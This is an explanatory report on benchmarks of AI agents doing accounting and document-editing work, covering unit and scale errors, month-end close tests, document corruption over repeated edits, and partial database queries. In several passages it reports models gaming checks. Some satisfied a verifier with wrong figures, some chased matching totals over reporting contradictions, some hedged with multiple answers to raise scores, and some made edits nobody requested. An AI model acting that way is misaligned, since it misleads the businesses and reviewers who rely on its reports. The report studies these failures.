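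The better argument against using AI here is its speed. Protos notes that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits, or saved code changes, in the past week. That is over 140 a day, or about one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Some commits are trivial and some are automatic, so the count is a poor measure of work. But nobody can check the numerical output of every change at that rate, and a project that produces code this quickly needs automated tests more than a slower one does. Moonwell had lost $5.4 million to the October and November failures before this code existed, so its need for tests was already clear.

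### How often models get numbers wrong

One incident can't show how common such errors are. Error rates vary widely across published tests, largely because the tests use different tasks.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, October 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculation problems. Most of the team work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. The chatbots, all now old, got between 45.2% and 63% right. Rounding or precision problems made up 34.7% of the errors, wrong arithmetic 33.4% and unit errors 0.0%.

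Both results look more dramatic than they are because an answer had to match the calculator's display exactly. One problem asked what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5%, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27, and DeepSeek's $53,890.45 was marked wrong for being $1.82 off. An error that small would annoy a bookkeeper, who would find it during reconciliation, but it wouldn't cause serious financial harm.

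The count of zero unit errors depends on how the team classified mistakes. It classified a failure to convert a temperature to kelvins as a "wrong assumption", a category that made up 11.8% of errors. It classified treating an annual interest rate as a monthly rate under "wrong parameters", which made up 4.7%. Many people would call both unit errors. The questions also stated their units plainly, so the models didn't have to find them in a document.

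In an accounts department, finding the unit is often the hard part. Nandula (2026) tested this in *Show Your Work*, using company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a table may state "in millions" once at the top and omit it from the figures below. Ten open models, small enough for a company to run on one graphics card, each answered 1,000 questions. For each figure, they had to give the value, the scale, the page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked whether the page was among those shown to the model, whether the quotation was genuine and whether it contained the number.

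Across the ten models, 944 answers gave a wrong value and still passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. Another 30% came from the wrong column or period of the right line, as when one model gave Bank of America's net change in derivatives as −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million. The checker could not detect either kind of error, because the quotation was real and contained the number. Nandula sorted the errors with a fixed rule and did not carry out a planned manual review of the categories, so the shares are approximate.

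The scale and unit errors come to about 538 of 10,000 answers, or 5.4%. At that rate, an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month would get the scale wrong on about 108 of them. The real figure should be lower, since most invoices print their amounts in full and many companies use stronger models. But even a much lower rate could be expensive, because each error changes an amount by a factor of a thousand or a million.

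Nandula also tried two remedies. In the first, the program told a model which check its answer had failed and let it try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it couldn't reduce the number of wrong answers that passed, because models retried only answers that had failed. For four models, that number rose significantly. Microsoft's Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers that passed, since a model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong number.

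The second remedy, letting models reason at length before answering, worked better. Fewer wrong answers passed the check for each of the five ranked models with such a mode, and the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b halved, from 112 to 56 per 1,000. The models generated 8 to 67 times as much text when reasoning this way. Nandula suggests a stronger checker that also requires the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, which would be a form of unit tracking for documents.

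Moonwell's software confused a ratio with an amount, and models make the same mistake when reading financial documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 error types, based on recurring failures in models' answers about company filings. One type covers millions read as billions, ratios read as absolute values, and mismatched currencies or units.

### Decimal commas

Mixing up English and German number formats can also cause thousandfold errors, as *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) points out.

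In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 336 sums in six formats. When the models could answer in any format, most coped, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly. When they had to answer in the format of the question, accuracy was lowest for numbers like 922.436,38, the usual style in much of Europe and Latin America. In the team's statistical model, this style had a coefficient of −2.259 relative to the American one, so the odds of a correct answer were about a tenth as high (e^−2.259 ≈ 0.10), other things being equal. Telling the models which symbols were in use barely helped, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. Many of the failures were probably punctuation errors in the answer, so the result doesn't show how often models make thousandfold errors. The study suggests that a company with European suppliers should put sample invoices in an agent's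 instructions instead of a sentence explaining the number format.

The program that checks the numbers can have the same fault. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tested a model in Greek, reports that its own scoring code removed every comma before reading a number. The code read the Greek 3,5 (three and a half) as 35, and 114.200 (a little over 114 thousand) as 114.2. Only 5 of 1,100 scored answers were affected. An audit of the code for another use found the fault, which no set of English test questions would have revealed.

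## Closing a company's books: AccountingBench and APEX-Accounting

At the end of each month, a company's accountants turn its transactions into finished accounts, a process called the month-end close. They enter whatever is missing from the ledger, record costs the company has run up but not yet paid, and reconcile the ledger with bank statements and other records. *The Close Agent* (2026), a proposal for handing this work to an agent, says the close usually takes 5 to 10 business days. A double payment or an invoice entered at 100 times its amount should come to light during the close if nobody has noticed it earlier.

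AccountingBench tested AI models on a year of one real company's books, and APEX-Accounting tested them on 160 tasks from invented companies. In both, the models often got much of the work right and still produced wrong accounts.

### How an invented entry hides missing data

Suppose the ledger shows $80,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $77,000. The accountant finds that the ledger is missing a $2,500 payment to a supplier and $500 in bank fees. After she enters both, the ledger also shows $77,000, and a document supports each entry.

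Somebody who can't find the missing items could enter a $3,000 "miscellaneous expense". Accountants call this a plug. Double-entry bookkeeping doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that every entry have two equal sides, here $3,000 less cash and $3,000 more expense. The reconciliation now shows no difference, but the supplier's invoice is still listed as unpaid, so the company may pay it again next month. If the company recorded the $2,500 cost when the invoice arrived, it has also counted that cost twice.

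Both methods pass a check that the totals agree. The plug is less work for an agent told to bring the difference to zero.

### AccountingBench: from 1% to 15%

Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench in July 2025. In this benchmark, AI models had to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using one year of its financial data. Penrose compared the models' balances with a human accountant's.

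*The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Each close starts from the previous month's balances, so an error in January is still there in December. Carried-over errors alone probably don't explain the result, since twelve errors of 1%, all in the same direction, would add up to only 12% or 13%. The models also seem to have done worse in the later months than in the first. According to Public Accountant, they sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, and then struggled to correct them. Eventually they gave up on correcting the books, which introduced more errors.

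An accountant who reviewed the books each month could have stopped this while the error was still about 1%. A limit on the size of each entry would have helped much less, because a large total error can build up from entries of ordinary size. The test used models from mid-2025 and one company's books, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The way the errors accumulated is still relevant to any agent that builds on its own earlier work.

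### Pressure to make the totals agree

A later experiment shows what can happen when a model gets an automated warning that its accounts don't add up. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 710 bundles of invented invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. For 480 bundles, the models had to write the ledger entries and produce a balance sheet. The other 230 each contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with a wrong total, which the models were supposed to report instead of producing a balance sheet.

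The best model got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of the ordinary cases. Some models did the bookkeeping much better than the final summary. A fixed ledger program produced a correct balance sheet from DeepSeek Chat's entries 47.3% of the time, but the balance sheet DeepSeek reported was correct only 6.7% of the time. This is easy to fix by having the accounting software calculate the totals.

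In a follow-up on 143 bundles, the program compared each model's balance sheet with the one its own entries implied, sent it the differences, and allowed one revision. For example, the program might report that the model had submitted current assets of $48,500 when its entries gave $51,300. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for models from three families. But the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting the planted contradictions. The feedback covered only whether the totals matched, and these models may have treated matching totals as the goal. In a real close, this would produce more balance sheets that match the entries but fewer warnings about missing or conflicting records.

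A company could block unsupported plug entries by requiring a supporting document for every entry, but the software would also have to check that the document matches the entry. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right account and amount, and firmer instructions about citing documents lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points.

### What APEX-Accounting tested

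APEX-Accounting comes from Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 10 invented companies, each as it stood at a month-end, with its accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each company's design included a list of the contradictions planted in its files.

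The agent gets a short request, much as a junior accountant would, and has to find the relevant files itself, 7.5 per task on average. Of the 160 tasks, 61 are reconciliations, and the rest involve entering transactions, explaining changes from budget or earlier periods, and calculating costs that belong to the month. An AI judge checks the agent's final answer against yes-or-no criteria, 13.7 per task on average.

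One published example shows how a reconciliation can go wrong even when nobody invents an entry. A law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them, so they belong in an asset account rather than an expense account. The task was to compare the firm's list of these costs with the asset account and check whether the firm had classified its costs correctly.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list and the account both totalled $0.00. It also found three mislabelled transactions worth $2,950. It concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment, pending a review of records for two other cases. But the firm had booked $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an expense, when they belonged in the asset account. The fees were missing from both the list and the account, so the two matched despite the error.

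The model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them. It then took the empty account as evidence that nothing was wrong. The error came from a partial record, and comparing the two balances more carefully would not have helped. The model had to start from the bills and work out where each one belonged.

### Once in eight tries, or every time

Benchek and colleagues ran each of nine models eight times on every task. A run passed only if it met every criterion. They report how often a single run passed, how many tasks a model solved at least once in eight tries (Pass@8), and how many it solved all eight times (Pass^8). The table gives the results for five of the models.

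| Model | Criteria met | Single run passed | Solved at least once in 8 | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's successes were concentrated on a small group of tasks. If every run on every task had an independent 9.5% chance of passing, the model would have solved

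1 − (1 − 0.095)^8 ≈ 55%

of the tasks at least once and practically none of them eight times. Instead it solved about a fifth at least once. On those tasks, it passed roughly 47% of its runs (9.5 / 20.1).

The last column matters most for unattended work. A company has no answer key for its own books, so if an agent gets a task right once in eight tries, someone has to redo much of the accounting to find out which result is correct. To leave a task to an agent, the company needs to know in advance that the agent will get it right every time.

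Even eight passes in a row are limited evidence. An agent with a 69% chance of success per run would pass all eight about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The eight runs also used the same files, whereas a company's files change every month. The leading models differ by only a task or so in this column, since 2.6% is about four tasks and 1.9% is about three.

Because results vary between runs, a company could run the same task several times and have a person review any disagreement. This would catch errors that appear in only some runs but miss those that recur every time. There may be many of the latter, since for 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run. In a part of the study that capped spending at $50 per task, a run cost $32.36 on average with Fable 5 and $5.25 with Muse Spark 1.1, so eight runs would cost about $259 and $42 respectively.

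### Why the strongest models failed

Benchek and colleagues had an AI judge sort 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models into failure categories they had developed with accountants. In 53 of these runs, the main failure was in reasoning. The model usually had the right documents and often the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule or used the wrong source.

None of the 74 failures was a tool-use error. An alarm for unrepaired tool errors would have been useful in the ThinkingBox tests, but it probably would not have gone off here.

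In one case, Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose. It treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. Before the organisation spends the money, an accountant can correct the mistake with a reversing entry. Afterwards, the organisation would have to find $15,000 elsewhere or ask the donor to approve the spending retroactively.

Seven of the 74 runs failed because the model dropped or contradicted its own correct result. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, describe how a model may find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry. Ordinary software could help if the agent added each discrepancy to a list as it found it, and the software blocked the month's close until every item had a correction or an explanation. This would address only about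 a tenth of the failures, and a model could still supply a bad explanation.

A second model might not be a good reviewer either. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. In a manufacturing task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted a wrong cost difference taken from the same source.

### Better software around the model

The main results come from a simple setup in which the model calls tools in a loop until it gives an answer. Mercor and Ramp also built an accounting-specific harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It blocks duplicate tool calls, checks the format of each request, runs actions one at a time when they change records, and lets the model pass smaller jobs to helper agents.

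Some of these protections are sensible. Blocking identical calls, for example, could stop an agent from paying twice after a dropped connection. But across the eight models tested both ways, the new harness raised the share of criteria met by only 1.2 points on average. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, and without it the average gain was 0.3. This is what one would expect if the main problem is judgment, because the harness still lets through a well-formed request to post the wrong amount.

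Ramp reports much larger gains for its commercial product. *What's in your Stack?* puts the product 10.1 points ahead of Claude Code running Opus 5, and 31.7 points ahead of Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, on the APEX-Accounting tasks and 12 of Ramp's own. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each product ran in its own environment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from Ramp's software and how much from the model inside it. The result is compatible with that of the harness test, since Kern and colleagues note that the harness test left out the product's accounting skills, memory and controls. Those controls include having a person approve entries that need judgment before they are posted, which may matter more to a customer than the extra points.

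### How far the low scores can be trusted

APEX-Accounting is harder than an average month of bookkeeping. Its builders started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models did well on them, and kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for three of those models. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would fail in a typical accounts department.

The all-or-nothing measures are also severe, since one minor omission fails a whole run, as in ThinkingBox. In a comparison with human experts, the AI judge wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met (2.6%). If such mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to an average task would get full marks only about 70% of the time (0.974^13.7), and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only about 6% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster around a few ambiguous criteria, which would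 make the effect smaller, and the judge also wrongly passes some criteria. But a single wrongly failed criterion fails the whole run, so the true share of tasks that a model solves every time is still likely to be higher than 2.6%.

The study has no proper human score to compare with the models' scores. The closest is a quality check in which independent experts solved 20 tasks from scratch. Their answers fully matched the official ones on 19 tasks and differed on 3 of 276 criteria overall. The check was meant to test the tasks, not measure human performance, and the sample was small, but the result suggests that the models' low scores aren't due to unfair questions.

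No one reviewed the agents' work before grading either, though a senior accountant normally would. A reviewer can change the outcome considerably. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality.

The builders removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, partly because those tasks needed a person to answer. This probably makes the agents look better, since asking is often the best thing an accountant can do when data is missing, and the test doesn't measure whether agents do it. The test also leaves out work in several currencies, where the decimal and unit errors described earlier would be more likely.

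### Narrow tasks and newer models

Companies that sell accounting software report much higher scores on smaller parts of the job. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 first of 42 models, at 84.2%. The same model met 40.8% of the criteria in APEX-Accounting. In an earlier round of DualEntry's test, covered in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the best of 19 models scored 77.3%.

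The average combines very different scores across tasks. ERP News reports that models in DualEntry's test scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on the month-end close. The test DualEntry describes has 101 questions, and only 12 are about the close, so each of those 12 changes the close score by more than eight percentage points. The lower scores on the close are consistent with APEX-Accounting, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

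Models have improved quickly at narrow tasks such as classifying transactions. In 2025, the software company Digits tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions, and Public Accountant reports that no general-purpose model classified more than 70% correctly. A later test, Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, gave 2,000 transactions from four businesses to leading models, outsourced accountants and the company's own product. The models beat the accountants, and Digits' product came out ahead. Digits' commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but a panel of professional accountants set the correct answers. Classifying transactions is also easier to supervise than a whole close, because a person can check each answer separately.

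These tests mostly use tidy questions. *Finch* takes 384 tasks from real office work, with 1,710 spreadsheets containing 27 million cells, and keeps the mess that such files accumulate. It complements APEX-Accounting, which uses invented companies and deliberately planted contradictions.

Newer models have higher scores on APEX-Accounting too. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon as meeting 71.5% of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 70.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 56.4% in July. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, and the judge penalises hedged answers. Those changes may explain some of Argon's 15-point gain over Fable 5. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

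The penalty for hedging followed a problem with another Mercor test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where only one was right. The old judge checked only whether the correct answer was present. A human reader could at least see from such a response that the model was unsure. An agent that posts entries by itself has to pick one amount, so credit for hedged answers overstates how well it would do.

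Consistency was also higher on the revised version of that test, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four tries and failed at least once on the rest. Four successes are easier to achieve than eight, the professions are different, and Mercor had rewritten the tasks to make the correct answer clearer. But the gap from July's 2.6% is wide enough that the July figure probably no longer describes the best agents.

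## DELEGATE-52: documents that lose content as models edit them

A model can also damage a record that was correct when it received it. An agent that reorganises a ledger, for example, has to carry over every entry unchanged. In April 2026, three Microsoft researchers published DELEGATE-52, a test for this kind of damage (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*). They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, Python programming and music notation. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, by the study's measure.

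### An edit and its inverse

Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing thousands of those takes a lot of work. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that can be exactly reversed. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first gets an instruction to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then another to merge those files in date order. A model that does both perfectly returns the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error the model introduced.

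Each instruction goes to a new session, which sees the files but none of the earlier conversation. A program then compares the result with the original. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each field, so that harmless changes cost nothing. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% of the score each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg has no effect, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score. The score after *k* edits is

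RS@*k* = similarity(original, document after *k* edits),

where 100% is a perfect match. It exists only for even numbers of edits, because the document has to be back in its original form. A score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are missing, since one wrong quantity can cost more than a sentence of rewording.

The method misses some errors. If a model puts a train ticket in the "food" file but leaves the entry unchanged, merging the files returns the entry to its place and the score is still perfect. Models also sometimes did only part of an edit, which makes it easier to reverse, and an AI judge classified 16.7% of the steps it examined this way. The score therefore measures how well content survives, and a model with a high score may still have done the requested job badly.

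### Twenty edits

The main test chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. Each document was a few pages long, or 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need.

The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) were ready.

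The table gives the scores of five models. The last column shows what each model would have scored after 20 edits if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Forecast for 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
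| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

These models are no longer the newest, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later ones or an independent replication. Newer models would probably do better, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Laban and colleagues didn't give the same edits to people, so their results don't show how a careful clerk would compare.

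### Errors accumulate, but not at a constant rate

The simplest theory of accumulating errors is that each round trip destroys the same share of what is left. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip, so after ten it should have kept

0.943^10 ≈ 56%.

It actually kept 71.5%. All 19 models did better than this forecast because the damage slowed. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of its score in the first round trip, about 3% in the fifth and less than 1% in the tenth.

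Repetition explains part of this. Most documents had fewer than ten edit tasks, so later round trips reused earlier tasks, and repeating an edit does less harm than making a new one. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored about 87% when it repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times, but about 67% when the edits varied. An agent that performs one routine task on a file may therefore do much less damage than one that handles varied requests.

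But the slowdown began before any edit had repeated. A likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. As an invented example, suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the easy half is still intact and the hard half is down to about 30%, for an average of 65%. That is much closer to the real result than the 56% we would get if every document lost content at the same rate.

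A short test can easily mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two edits and almost 16 points apart after 20. Gemini 3 Flash started 6.4 points behind Mistral Large 3 and finished slightly ahead. The five best models after two edits were also the five best after 20, so short tests are good enough for choosing a shortlist of models, but they are a poor guide to how much of a file will survive a month of edits.

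The losses continued past 20 edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models, reusing the same tasks, even GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%. Errors built up similarly in AccountingBench.

### A few large failures

In individual runs, a model typically gets through several round trips almost perfectly and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, although the averages suggest a small loss with each edit. Laban and colleagues call any drop of at least 10 points critical. These drops account for at least 80% of the total loss for every model.

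With GPT-5.4, 55.2% of runs had at least one critical drop within 20 edits. Critical drops removed an average of 26.4 points across all runs, or about 48 points in each run that had any (26.4 / 0.552). Smaller drops removed only about 6 points per run. A company that used GPT-5.4 this way would end up with many files in good condition, many badly damaged, and few near the average loss of 28.5%.

This makes the failures hard to find in a trial. Only 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical drop in the first round trip. Someone who checked carefully after that round trip and then stopped would have missed three-quarters of the runs that went badly wrong by the end. Better models still have this problem. They have fewer critical drops, but the drops come later, when users may have stopped checking.

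### Why the damaged file looks normal

No tool in this process returns an error, and the result usually still looks like a plausible ledger or recipe. How easily a person notices the damage depends on whether content is missing or wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting items, such as ledger entries. If the original has 100 entries and the edited version has 95 and scores 75%, they attribute 5 points of the 25-point loss to deletion and the other 20 to corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong.

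Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models' errors are rarer but harder to see, because a few altered amounts in a file of the right length are harder to spot than a file that has shrunk by half. The count is crude, because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the method counts the loss as corruption. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28–43%. The corruption it found included invented content, arithmetic errors, duplicated entries and edits that the model never reversed.

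Asking another model to compare the two versions is a weak check. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 100, how closely damaged documents matched their originals. When the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the real scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked so much like the originals. A judge that had to list every difference might do better than one that gives only an overall rating.

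Newer tests of agents that edit Word files measure this kind of damage too. *WordInferBench* (2026) separately scores whether an agent preserved the content it wasn't asked to change. *WordEval* (2026) looks for failures that a comparison of the visible text or a screenshot would miss.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

GPT-5.4 lost more content from longer documents. Laban and colleagues took one long document from each of five fields, including accounting, and cut each to several lengths. After 20 edits, the model kept 91.4% of the content in versions of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in versions of about 10,000. Many company ledgers are far longer than 10,000 tokens.

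The DELEGATE-52 paper says the effect of document length snowballs, which seems too strong. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Ten times as many edits therefore did about five times as much extra damage, which means the damage accumulated steadily, with some slowing. For a business, this means an agent should get only the part of a file it needs, if the task allows it.

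The irrelevant files also lowered the models' scores. For the Hack Club ledger, they included a list of accounts and the expense policy, which an agent could easily find in the same folder. Removing such files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20. It raised the scores of the other three models in this comparison by between 2.8 and 8.4 points after 20 edits. A test of only a few edits would have missed most of this harm.

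The kind of edit made some difference. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks that required one kind of operation and 82.6% on tasks that combined five. Splitting and merging files, and sorting items into categories, were among the hardest operations, and the ledger task involves both. But each kind of operation explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. Models did better with repetitive, highly structured text than with ordinary prose.

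### Why tools didn't help

In the main test, models had no tools and wrote out the whole edited document, so they could alter any line. An agent with tools could change only the lines it needs to, but when Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic set of tools, they scored an average of 6 points lower after 20 edits than they had without them. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

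VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* reports that tools made performance worse, which is true of the tools tested, but they were a poor test of careful editing. The models could read a file, write a file, delete a file and run Python code. They had no command for replacing a single passage, so they had to write a program to do that or produce the whole file again. GPT-5.1 wrote out the whole file in 81% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Much of the experiment therefore repeated the original method with extra steps, and the models processed two to five times as much text.

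Laban and colleagues warn in the paper that better tooling might improve results. Their follow-up in May, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. This is reasonable, although Microsoft sells such systems and the follow-up doesn't measure how much they help.

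Software development has the most mature tools, but agents there still change more than they need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot coding agent with 18 models. They undid each part of an agent's change separately and reran the tests to see whether the task needed it. On one of their two sets of tasks, an average of 11% of the code units in a change were unnecessary, and 89% of those altered how the program behaved. Some of these unnecessary changes may have been improvements that the tests didn't cover, but nobody had asked for them.

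### Limits on what an edit may change

Danjou argues in *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation* that programmers solved this problem for human workers long ago, with automatic checks that run on every change. Most documents outside programming have no such checks, so somebody has to decide what must stay the same.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets hard limits for each edit. If a user asks for a new title on a paper, the limits might allow changes to one file and at most two lines, and require the author's name and the section labels to remain. One AI model proposes the limits from the user's instruction and a second reviews them. Ordinary software then enforces them, and the model doing the editing can't loosen them once it has prepared its changes.

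The system also blocks a save if the file has changed since the agent read it. Otherwise, if a colleague revised one section while the agent was working on another, the agent could erase that revision by writing back the whole file from its older copy. DELEGATE-52 doesn't cover this silent failure.

Chen and colleagues planted a fault in each of 30 tasks and tested five ways of editing, with about 180 runs each. Two methods that edited selected passages without limits on which lines the agent could change let 132 and 120 of the planted faults into the saved files. With limits, no fault got through, and the agents completed 89% of the tasks, or 84% when a second model reviewed the limits. Replacing the whole file also let no planted faults through, but it completed only 8 of 179 tasks. The team treats these results as descriptive because one run failed during setup, which broke a rule they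 had fixed in advance. The planted faults were also of the kinds the limits were designed to stop. A wrong figure on a line the agent was allowed to change would still get through.

Splitting a ledger moves every entry, so a cap on changed lines doesn't suit the ledger task. A program can instead compare the number of entries and the sum of the amounts before and after. This catches a missing entry or a single altered amount, but not a wrong date or two errors that cancel out.

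A stronger check uses the study's own method, but with a script instead of the model reversing the edit. After the agent has split the ledger, a short script merges the files, sorts the entries by date and compares them with the saved original. It would find every altered, missing or duplicated entry, but not entries the agent had put in the wrong category. If the company ran the script after each split, staff could restore the last good copy before anyone used the damaged one.

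## OfficePrism: acting on the wrong or partial record

Even when a company's records are complete and correct, an agent can make a mistake by reading only some of them or changing the wrong one. The database gives no warning because the agent's request is valid.

### How a query returns part of the data

An agent rarely sees a whole database and instead works with the results of its queries. Suppose it has to find out how much a customer called Hart Supplies owes. A search for that name may miss invoices under "Hart Trading", the customer's old name. A filter for "open" invoices leaves out any that the software labels "disputed". Many tools also split long results into pages, and the agent has to request each page after the first.

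A join combines two tables by matching a shared field, such as a customer number. The usual kind drops rows without a match, so an invoice with a mistyped customer number disappears from the result. A join can also repeat rows. For example, an invoice with two part-payments may appear twice and be counted twice in a sum. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, points out that different systems may use different identifiers for the same customer. A query that uses the wrong identifier can return nothing without raising an error.

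As an example, say Hart Supplies has 130 open invoices averaging $1,200 and a credit limit of $150,000. It wants to order another $25,000 of goods on credit. The agent asks for the open invoices, and the tool returns 100, the most it puts on a page. If these also average $1,200, the agent calculates

100 × $1,200 = $120,000,

which leaves $30,000 of credit, so it approves the order. The customer actually owes

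130 × $1,200 = $156,000.

That was already $6,000 over the limit, and the new order raises it to $181,000. If the tool lists the newest invoices first, the missing 30 are the oldest and the most likely to be overdue. The agent may then also report that it found no overdue invoices, because there were none on the page it read.

It is unclear how often agents stop at the first page. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. For two of the tools, 37% and 28% of responses exceeded an 8,000-token limit, yet the agents never requested a second part of any response. This did not hold in two other sets of logs. Coding agents also often need only one relevant file, whereas an agent calculating a sum needs every row.

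Sometimes the agent can't tell that there is a second page. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, had an AI model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that cap their results, excluding those from benchmarks, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed. Most of these tools use an interface that does indicate when there are more. Stripe's interface, for example, returns a field called has_more, but its list_customers tool drops that field before the agent sees the result, which would be easy to fix.

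### 101 failures in an invented company

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026, tested agents on 420 office tasks at an invented company with 75 employees and seven business functions, including finance, procurement and legal affairs. Each task stays within one function, so coordination between departments can't cause a failure. The agent gets a request in Chinese, between 135 and 198 tools, and a database of roughly 5,000 to 17,000 records. The 105 simplest tasks contain one direct request, 140 require the agent to use the result of one step in the next, and 175 combine elements such as filters, conditions and totals.

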